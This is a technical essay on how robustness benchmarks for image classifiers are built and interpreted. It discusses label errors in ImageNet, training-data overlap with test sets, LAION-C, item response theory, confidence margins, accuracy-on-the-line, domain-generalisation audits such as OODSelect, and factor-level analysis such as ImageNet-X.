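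Using the worst score instead of an average is also a choice. It makes sense when an attacker can pick any method, but it gives a rare kind of damage as much influence as a common one. A buyer can avoid much of this problem by setting a minimum for each kind of robustness that matters in use and comparing only the models that meet every minimum. The minimums are still value judgements, but the buyer makes them openly, and a very high score on one test cannot make up for failing another.

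## What makes a set of test images informative?

Every robustness score depends on the images behind it, and even the best metric is of little use on a poor set. Chaparro Quiñones listed this as one of the three gaps: how to determine whether a dataset is informative. A test set is informative if its results separate models by the property the test claims to measure. For a robustness test, this requires five conditions:

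- The labels are correct.
- The model has not in effect trained on the test images, or on others very like them.
- There is room between the best current score and the highest score anyone could reach.
- Different models get different results.
- There are enough images to distinguish real differences from luck.

### Wrong labels

ImageNet's labels mostly come from the search terms that found the pictures, and minimally trained online workers checked them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used trained models to flag images with improbable labels and showed each flagged image to five people. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They found 15 errors among MNIST's 10,000 test images, 54 among CIFAR-10's 10,000 and 2,916 among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which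 researchers normally use for testing. The ImageNet figure, 5.8%, is a minimum because nobody checked the images the models had not flagged.

For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the whole ImageNet validation set and draw a box around every object that stands out at first sight. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Some classes are themselves faulty. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes with the help of ecologists and found that 11.5% are not clearly defined and 11.9% overlap with others.

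Wrong labels lower the highest score a model can get by classifying images correctly. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a model that names only objects in the picture scores at most 88%. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) lists a model with 90.1% accuracy on the original labels. At that error rate, the model must be reproducing the wrong label on at least 2% of the images. Northcutt and colleagues had already found that, on mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the errors did not change the overall ranking of models, but they calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

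ImageNet-C uses the same photographs, so it inherits their labels.

### Hard images are often mislabelled ones

When models start to do very well on a test set, researchers often keep only the images the models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to measure how many such images in ImageNet's validation set are mislabelled. One ResNet-50 misclassifies a quarter of the set, and 28% of those images have a wrong label. Keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong leaves 1,892, and 61% of those with a clear verdict are mislabelled.

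Selecting images that models get wrong favours mislabelled ones, because a good model's answer nearly always disagrees with a wrong label. Guo's figures imply that about one in five mislabelled images passes the strictest filter, compared with about one in 60 correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images that pass are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model could name, which is what such a filter is supposed to find.

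Published test sets have the same problem. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a strong model misclassified under all 324 crops, and 32% of those taken from ImageNet have no correct label. ImageNet-A also started from model failures, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects, and Guo estimates that only 10% of its labels are wrong. When Guo applied ImageNet-A's filter to ImageNet's photographs without the human step, 24.1% of the remaining images were mislabelled, so the human step probably reduced the share of wrong labels.

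Label errors do not always change the ranking of models much. Correcting the labels on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard changed the best model's accuracy by 1.0 point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. There is also no perfect set of labels to compare with. Two complete relabellings of ImageNet agree on only 86% of the images about whether the original label is right.

### ImageNet-C and web-scraped training data

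ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions fall into four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Fifteen types of damage, each applied at five levels of severity, produce 75 versions of each validation photograph and 3.75 million images in all. Software generates the damage and varies it where possible, so the fog differs from picture to picture.

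Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how models handle corruptions that were absent from their training data, so they discouraged researchers from training on the test corruptions and asked those who did to say so. This rule was reasonable when most models were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. It is hard to follow for a model trained on a collection such as LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned images from the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and related ideas, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage.

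If a model's training data may have included many blurred photographs, a good score on the blurred images in ImageNet-C could come from that training rather than from an ability to handle unfamiliar damage. A buyer who only wants to know how well the model copes with blur can still use the score.

### Duplicates and shared style

The same doubt applies to test sets of drawings and paintings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) studied CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, and used its embeddings to find the most similar training image for each test image. The LAION-400M training set contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04% of them. ImageNet's training set also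 contains near-duplicates of 2.67% of ImageNet's validation images, so clean accuracy is also measured partly on images that overlap with the training data.

A CLIP model got 35% of the sketches right when its training data had nothing similar and up to 69% when it had a duplicate. To test how much this mattered, the team removed the 8.3 million training images that were closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet's training set, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They expected about 14% from a model trained on ImageNet alone with the same clean accuracy, so they concluded that close matches were not the main explanation for the model's accuracy on sketches.

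*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same group, largely overturned this conclusion. The researchers found that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's reduced training data still consisted of renditions such as sketches and paintings. A training sketch may help a model learn how sketches look even if it doesn't duplicate a test image. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, used it to assemble 57 million photographs, and trained CLIP from scratch on these and on two mixed sets of the same size. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

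| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model classified fewer than half as many renditions correctly when its training data contained none, although it did slightly better on photographs. Training on similar pictures probably explains much of the vision-language models' success on unusual pictures in Hesse and colleagues' comparison.

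For a test of unfamiliar styles to be fair, the tester has to know which styles the training data contained, not just remove duplicates. That is impossible if the developer keeps the data secret.

### How much room is left?

If the best model scores 85%, it can gain 15 more points if a perfect score is possible, but only three if label errors limit the score to 88%. Heavy damage to the images also lowers the limit. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses ImageNet-C, omits the highest severity because the damage often hides the object.

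Testers can estimate the highest achievable score on a test set by correcting the labels or by giving people the same task. They can also train a model on the test's own distortions. That model's score shows that the images contain enough information to reach at least that score, but it doesn't measure robustness to new distortions.

### Which images separate models?

A test image helps distinguish between models only if some classify it correctly and others don't. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared 11 very different models, including CLIP, an adversarially trained network and one small enough for a phone. They counted 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images as "trivial", because practically all the models got them right, and 11.5% as "impossible", because practically all got them wrong. Only the other 42.5% could reveal differences between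 the models. People shown one trivial and one impossible image could tell which was easier for networks 81% of the time.

*Item response theory*, which exam designers use to choose questions, makes this idea more precise. In a common version, the probability that a model classifies an image correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b))),

where s is the model's skill, b the image's difficulty and a its *discrimination*, meaning how sharply the image separates stronger models from weaker ones. Software estimates all three from a table of which models got which images right.

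Take two models with skills of 0 and 1, and an image with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. The weaker model has a 27% chance of classifying the image correctly, and the stronger one has a 73% chance. If the difficulty is −3 instead, the chances are 99.8% and 99.97%, so the image hardly distinguishes the models. The information an image gives about a model's skill is a² · P · (1 − P), where a is the image's discrimination and P is the model's probability of classifying it correctly. For a given discrimination, this is largest when P is 50%. For a model with a skill halfway between these two, about 270 of the easy images give as much information as one of the harder ones.

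Discrimination can also help find label errors. If stronger models do worse on an image than weaker ones, a is negative, and somebody should check the label. However, the estimates depend on which models are in the table. The formula also assumes a single skill, but different kinds of robustness are only loosely related, so testers should fit it separately to each kind.

### Difficulty for people

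*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of difficulty meant not to change with every new model. The team showed people an image for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, covered it with a pattern, and asked which of 50 objects it contained. An image's *minimum viewing time* is the shortest time at which at least half the viewers recognised the object. The team collected 200,382 answers on 4,771 images from ImageNet and ObjectNet, which contains household objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

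Nearly 90% of performance on these datasets comes from images that are easy for people. People found the two datasets about equally hard, but models do worse on ObjectNet, so its pictures are unfamiliar to models without being especially difficult to recognise. The team cropped every picture around its object, so viewing time does not measure how hard it is to find an object in a cluttered scene.

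Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measured difficulty relative to the training data instead. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, averaged their softmax scores for each test image, and calculated how evenly the average was spread over the ten classes. This *confusion score* requires no labels. It averaged 0.36 on CIFAR-10's own test set and between 0.54 and 0.64 on three newer collections with the same classes. A high score can mean that an image is unlike the training data or that it is unclear, so a tester also needs human results to tell which.

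### LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C for models trained on web images. They presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. It contains six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of a similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and misaligns its colours.
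- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** changes the brightness of the squares in a 14-by-14 grid.

The team chose 273 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, excluding any that showed objects from more than one class. Applying six distortions at five strengths to each photograph produced 131,040 images. The team tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

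Nineteen students did the same task in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials. They had practised on other distortions, so they could not get used to the ones in the test.

For each distortion, the table compares people with the best result among the models listed in the paper. The last column shows a large model's results after the team trained it on these distortions.

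| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person | Trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 97.8% |

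The best single model averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best person. Each student seems to have seen only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% must combine results from different people. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier.

Most of the models' lead comes from the last three distortions in the table. Stickers cover 66% of the object on average at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest, and the geometric shapes cover about as much. Li and colleagues suspect that models use the background that is still visible. If so, the models are better than people at guessing the class from the surroundings, but not necessarily at recognising a hidden object. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different images.

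The last column shows that models could still improve a lot on the test in 2025, except on the checkerboard, where the best ordinary model had already done better than the one trained on the distortions.

### New or merely difficult?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. They easily found web images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. Models also scored much lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. Finally, they computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features a network extracts from two image collections. The FID was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

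The low scores are weak evidence of novelty. A test of solid grey pictures would be even harder, but only because the pictures contain no information. Li and colleagues set the highest distortion strengths so that either people or a standard model would do no better than guessing, which guarantees low scores whether or not the distortions are new. ObjectNet's images, by contrast, are harder for models but not for people.

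The FID is better evidence because it does not depend on accuracy, but it reflects both the type of distortion and its strength. Very heavy blur, for example, could also move images far from typical web pictures. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist online, so the distortions are probably rare in web data rather than absent. A stronger test would search the training data for the most similar images, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for sketches, and compare distortions that people find equally hard.

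Li and colleagues also report that LAION-C separates models better than other test sets do. For nine models trained on LAION data, they give a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with an average of about 10% for other test sets. The 27% figure covers all strengths of distortion, so part of it may reflect differences between mild and severe distortion rather than between models. Four models in the paper's main results were first trained on LAION data, and their average scores (36.4%, 42.3%, 54.8% and 57.3%) have a standard deviation of only about 10 points.

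LAION-C ranks models differently from ImageNet-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so they order about one pair of models in six differently. The new ranking may better predict how models handle unexpected images, but Li and colleagues do not test this against real failures, and one of the distortions, a mosaic of tiny photographs, is unlikely to come from a camera. LAION-C is a sensible research test of whether models can cope with distortions they have not trained on, but a company that wants to use a classifier in fog would learn more from photographs of fog.

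LAION-C can become outdated in the same way as ImageNet-C. Its images are public, and once developers train on them, a high score will no longer show that a model can handle new distortions.

### How many images are enough?

A score from a limited number of images is partly luck. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent images, the score will be within

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

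of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The margin is largest at p = 50%.

| Number of images | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. The top row shows the size of the test in Chaparro Quiñones's experiment. In the LAION-C study, the accuracy of a student who classified 300 images with one distortion has a margin of error of nearly six points, so the best person's lead of 4.4 points on mosaics could be due to chance.

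The formula assumes independent images, and altered copies of one photograph are not independent. LAION-C has 131,040 images but only 4,368 photographs. The margin of error is 0.3 points if every image is counted and 1.5 points if only the photographs are. The larger margin is safer to use, since a photograph that is confusing to begin with will probably be confusing in all 30 versions. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a larger test set narrows the margin but does not remove the bias those labels introduce.

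### Comparing models in pairs

Suppose model A gets 520 of 1,000 images right and model B gets 500. If the models had been tested on different images, the margin for the difference between them would be about 4.4 points, so a lead of 2 points would mean little. If both were tested on the same images, we can also look at where they disagree:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 480 | 40 |
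| A wrong | 20 | 460 |

The 940 images on which both models are right or both are wrong cannot favour either one. The difference comes entirely from the other 60, which A wins by 40 to 20. Its margin is

1.96 · √(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/1,000) / 1,000,

or about 1.5 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be luck. If the models had disagreed on 500 images and A had won by 260 to 240, their scores would have been exactly the same, but the margin would have been 4.4 points again. The two scores alone do not show which case applies.

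Real models often fail on the same images. Meding and colleagues measured this with *error consistency*, which is 0 if two models share only as many errors as chance would produce and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images. Networks with an average accuracy of 69% had an error consistency of about 0.7, even when they differed in design or training method. For two such networks, one is right and the other wrong on about 13% of images, compared with 43% if their errors were independent. On 1,000 images, a paired comparison, which compares the models image by image, therefore reduces the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy from about 4.1 points to 2.2. An unpaired comparison would need more than three times as many images to be as precise. Other researchers can make the paired comparison only if testers publish each model's answer to every image as well as its overall score.

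## Do tests on naturally shifted images reveal reliance on shortcuts?

A model can score well even on a large, correctly labelled test set by relying on a *shortcut*, or spurious feature, which is a cue that goes with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells cows from camels by using the grass or sand in the image. It also describes a 2019 study of X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosing the condition, so a model that relies on it could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

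The models with the highest clean accuracy usually also do well on pictures from a different source. Such pictures seem a good way to catch models that rely on shortcuts, because the shortcuts may not work on them. If shortcuts did much harm, some of the models with the highest clean accuracy should do badly on these pictures.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* compared how well models did on ordinary and shifted test images, using more than 3,000 trained models that ranged from simple nearest-neighbour methods to transformers. The team plotted each accuracy on a stretched scale, using the function Φ⁻¹ from randomized smoothing, which spreads out values close to 0% and 100%. On this scale, most models lie close to a straight line:

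Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + b.

For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the shifted one accounts for 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy. The figure is 99.0% for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog and 98.4% for satellite images from later years than the training data. Larger networks, longer training and more training images from the same source moved models along the line but not off it. Models usually lose accuracy under the shift but keep their accuracy ranking.

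There are exceptions. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images, the line accounts for only 44% of the variation. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% clean accuracy scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital.

For simple linear classifiers, the paper offers a theoretical explanation. If the shift moves the images in a random direction, that direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the one a model uses to separate the classes, so all models lose accuracy in the same regular way. The pattern can break down completely if someone who knows the models chooses the direction.

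### Effective robustness

*Effective robustness* is a model's gain above the line:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + b).

The last term is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Take a line with a = 1 and b = −0.4:

| | Clean accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 81% | 81% | 0 points |
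| Model B | 80% | 67% | 72% | +5 points |

Model B may interest researchers because something about it reduced the effect of the shift. A buyer should still choose model A, as with relative mean corruption error.

The score also depends on the training data. The line comes from models trained on the same source as the ordinary test images, but for a model trained on other data, both test sets may be equally unlike its training images. *Accuracy on the Line* tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 pictures without further training and found that they followed a different line, losing less accuracy under the shift. Models that were also trained on CIFAR-10 followed the usual line. On wildlife camera photographs, however, pre-trained models followed a separate line even after further training on such photographs.

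Suppose model B was trained on web data, and further training on ordinary images raises its clean accuracy to 85% but leaves its shifted accuracy at 72%. The line now predicts a shifted accuracy of 74%, so B's effective robustness falls from +5 to −2 points, although it classifies as many shifted images correctly as before. High effective robustness can also come from training data that contained pictures like the shifted ones.

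### DomainBed

Researchers in *domain generalisation* develop training methods meant to make models ignore unstable cues. Their datasets contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and they train a model on some domains and test it on another.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine training methods and three ways of choosing a model's settings. Carefully implemented plain training, which pools all the images and minimises the average loss, performed as well as the best specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

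Scores on these datasets have risen a lot since then. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, 2025) point out that recent methods start from networks pre-trained on web data, so it is unclear whether the methods themselves have improved. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing on several domains and avoiding pre-training on labelled images, because this may leak information about the test.

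The 2020 result could mean that the special methods do not work, or that the tests do not penalise the shortcuts these methods are supposed to remove.

### When does a shift expose a shortcut?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the tests are at fault. They call a test set *misspecified* if its shift does not change the shortcuts enough to lower the accuracy of models that use them.

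Suppose one model uses only the shape of the animal and is right 80% of the time on every set of images. Another uses only the background, which matches the label in 90% of the training images.

| Images | Background matches label | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training source | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Mild shift | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Stronger shift | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Under the mild shift, the background model loses five points but still scores higher than the shape model. A tester who compared the two scores would conclude that the background model is more robust. The shape model scores higher whenever the match falls below 80%, which happens only under the stronger shift.

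Three members of the team, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, gave the general condition in an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024): a test is reliable if the link between the shortcut and the label either reverses or becomes weak enough compared with the noise.

How weak is weak enough depends on how the model uses the shortcut. Most networks can combine cues, and a combination is harder to expose. Suppose shape and background each give a score with independent, normally distributed noise. Write s for Φ⁻¹(0.80), the strength of the shape cue, t for Φ⁻¹(0.90), the strength of the background cue in training, and u for its strength in the test. A linear model that weights the two cues in the best way for the training data then has a test accuracy of

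Φ( (s² + t·u) / √(s² + t²) ).

| Accuracy from background alone | Accuracy from both cues | Accuracy from shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 93.7% | 80% |
| 85% | 90.8% | 80% |
| 70% | 81.6% | 80% |
| 60% | 75.0% | 80% |
| 10% (reversed) | 27.1% | 80% |

After the shift to 70%, which exposed the pure background model, the model that uses both cues still does better than one that ignores the background. Ignoring the background improves accuracy only when the background figure falls below about 67.5%.

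ColoredMNIST, in which each digit's colour is correlated with its label, is one dataset with a full reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes three of its domains. Colour predicts the label in the same direction in two of them and in the opposite direction in the third. Standard methods do well on the first two but badly on the third. Adding another domain with the reversed colours brought worst-case accuracy much closer to the median, so a reversal works best as a test if the model has not seen one in training.

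### The audit and what it can establish

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that under their conditions, clean and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. They checked image datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of more realistic shifts, and found such a correlation in most of the leading test sets. By their criterion, the sets with this correlation cannot show whether a method has removed a harmful shortcut, so plain training's good results on them are not evidence that it avoids shortcuts.

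A later study by Salaudeen and a different team reports correlations of 0.81 for PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to recognise sketches; 0.95 for VLCS, which combines four collections of object photographs; and 0.89 for the wildlife camera images of Terra Incognita. On the Camelyon tissue images, the correlation is 0.99 for one unfamiliar hospital and 0.80 for another, even though *Accuracy on the Line* had found no precise trend there. Whether a dataset passes can therefore depend on which models are compared. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) similarly argues that earlier studies could have missed inverse patterns because their design was biased.

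In this audit, a strong line is a good reason to doubt that a dataset penalises shortcuts. A missing line is weaker evidence that it does, because it can have other causes, as the results with Gaussian noise show. *Accuracy on the wrong line* finds that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative. A designer who wants to test for a particular shortcut should also measure how often it matches the label in each set of images.

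Stanford HAI lists three pieces of advice from the paper:

- Prefer test sets without accuracy on the line.
- Do not average results over datasets, because the average can hide important differences.
- Do not select models with evaluations that do not reflect the intended use.

### OODSelect

A dataset may fail the audit as a whole and still contain images that expose a shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the ordinary images and record which shifted images each model classifies correctly. The program then gives every shifted image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

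correlation(clean accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)².

The second term keeps the selection close to a chosen size S. The program repeats the search for many values of S, and the team recommends the largest selection whose correlation is −0.3 or lower. The table shows these selections for the image datasets. The last column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

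| Shifted images | Correlation on all images | Share selected | Correlation on selection | Rank correlation on selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
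| PACS | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Only the chest X-ray selection covers more than half of its test set. The negative correlation there does not depend on the lenient cut-off of −0.3, because it is still −0.83 when the selection covers 70% of the images. The evidence is much weaker for PACS and hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive, meaning that models with higher clean accuracy still tended to rank higher on those selections. The paper's claim that rank correlations leave its conclusions unchanged is true for the X-rays but not for these two datasets.

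### Could the selection create the pattern?

A program that can discard any test images can easily reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and model B classifies 700 correctly. Both are right on 600, only A is right on 200, only B is right on 100, and neither is right on the other 100. If the program discards the 200 images that only A gets right, 80% of the test set remains, and B now leads by 700 to 600. That lead comes entirely from the 100 images that only B gets right.

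The size of a selection therefore overstates how many images are affected. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), team member Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range matches the sizes of the selections. A correlation of −0.46 on 77% of the X-rays means that models that are better on average tend to have a lower average score on that group. It does not mean that the best model is the worst one for 77% of patients, because the group may include many patients on whom nearly all the models agree.

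To guard against accidental patterns, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to choose the best settings and the last 20% to calculate the reported correlations. If the selection program had merely exploited quirks of particular models, the pattern should have disappeared in the last group. They also repeated the test using entirely different network designs for selecting images and for calculating correlations, which changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions. The correlation stayed positive both for random selections and for selections of the images that looked least like the training data, so unfamiliar images alone do not explain the result.

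These checks are good evidence that the selected images share something that also affects new models, but it may not be a shortcut. OODSelect favours images that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones (negative discrimination, in item response theory), and these images may be mislabelled. For example, if an X-ray of a sick patient is labelled healthy, a model that guesses will match the wrong label about half the time, while an accurate model will predict "sick" and be marked wrong. New accurate models would also be marked wrong, so testing on held-out models cannot rule out mislabelling.

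The team responds that the most misclassified images have correlations near zero, so the method does not confuse shortcuts with general difficulty or label noise. But if practically every model fails on an image, there is no variation to correlate. For larger groups of difficult images, the correlation was sometimes clearly negative, such as −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays. Having doctors relabel a sample of the selected X-rays would be a better check.

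The evidence that the selections are coherent is also mixed. In Terra Incognita, the program tended to leave out well-centred bobcats in daylight and keep partly hidden ones and infrared pictures. In the X-ray selection, a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common than in the full set (68% compared with 61%), and the proportions by sex and race also differed significantly, but these differences are modest. Most of the other datasets don't record such details, so the team checked whether selections of different sizes overlapped more than chance would produce. They did, which shows that the program is consistent, but a person might still be unable to say what the images share. The team also asked AI models to describe the selections, but the results were unreliable, and one description of the everyday photographs in VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic".

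Vision-language models not trained further on these datasets showed positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on the selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

### Representative or revealing?

A company choosing a classifier might reasonably object that such tests can lead it to buy the worse product. If the background will match the label 85% of the time in use, the background model will make fewer mistakes than the shape model, but a test with a 70% match would favor the shape model. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this view, in which a correlation that holds in the aggregate is not spurious.

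*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) provides evidence from outside image recognition. It compared models on tables of data from several domains. Models that used every available feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes of the outcome, both in the original domain and in new ones. The paper concludes that it is up to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets on which these methods succeed. A dataset built so that shortcuts fail would not be enough, because it could not show how often shortcuts fail in practice.

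The objection is right about predicting average performance, provided that the company knows what its future images will look like, but often it does not. Suppose the company will install the classifier at many sites. At most of them the background matches 85% of the time, and the background model is five points more accurate than the other model. At the rest the background matches only 60% of the time, and the background model is 20 points less accurate. The two models are equally accurate overall if one site in five has the lower match rate. A representative test has to include the right proportion of these sites, and a few pilot sites may not be enough to estimate it.

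The average also doesn't show which images a model gets wrong. When 85% of images have the usual background, the background model is right on all of those and wrong on all the rest, while the shape model is right on 80% of each group. A tester who has recorded the backgrounds can see this by scoring the two groups separately, even in this mild test, where the background model has the higher average. The same representative images then provide both the average the company needs and a warning that the background model would misclassify a cow on a beach.

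## Why is it hard to tell from a score what a model gets wrong?

Testers can score each background separately only if they have recorded the backgrounds. A published robustness score is usually a single average, and two models can reach the same average in very different ways. Suppose half of a test's images are daytime scenes and half are night scenes:

| | Robust accuracy, day | Robust accuracy, night | Average |
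|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 85% | 35% | 60% |

If 80% of a camera's pictures were taken at night, A would still score 60% on them, but B would score 45%. An average over classes can hide a similar difference, for example if one model makes most of its mistakes on bicycles.

Even the separate scores show only where B fails, not which image features it relies on. B may depend on colour, which fades in the dark, or on fine texture, which sensor noise destroys. The table would look the same in both cases, but the developer would need a different fix for each.

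### Labelling what varies

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) labels all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by what makes them unusual. Trained annotators compared each image with three typical ones from its class, chosen as those a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. They ticked which of 16 factors made the image different, such as pose, background, lighting, size, texture, an object in the way or an unusual breed. Pose and background each differed in around 80% of images, so the team also picked one main factor per image, based on the annotator's written description.

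For each factor, they calculated

error ratio = error rate on images with that factor / error rate on all images.

If a model misclassifies 20% of all images and 40% of those where something blocks the object, the ratio of the second error rate to the first is 2. This means that blocked objects are twice as common among the model's errors as in the whole test set. The ratio doesn't show how many errors the model makes, because error rates of 1% and 2% would also give 2.

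One vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for texture, blocked objects and unusual subtypes, so it misclassified about a third of those images. Other models had much the same weaknesses. Across 209 models, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well, so models with equal averages may usually differ less than A and B do. But the study measured clean accuracy, and models with equal accuracy under attack may be less alike.

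Training on altered copies of images changed which differences models were robust to, sometimes in unwanted ways. Random colour changes made models more robust to differences in colour and brightness but less robust to differences in pose.

Models do worst on the factors where ImageNet's original labels are least accurate, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the models' weaknesses. For example, a model may seem to confuse dog breeds partly because the annotators confused them.

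### Changing one thing at a time

A partly hidden object may also be small or be in a cluttered room, so labels on existing photographs can't show which of these factors caused an error. Rendering software can change one factor and keep the others fixed. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) used it to place 3D models of everyday objects in realistic scenes and tested a ResNet-18 on the images.

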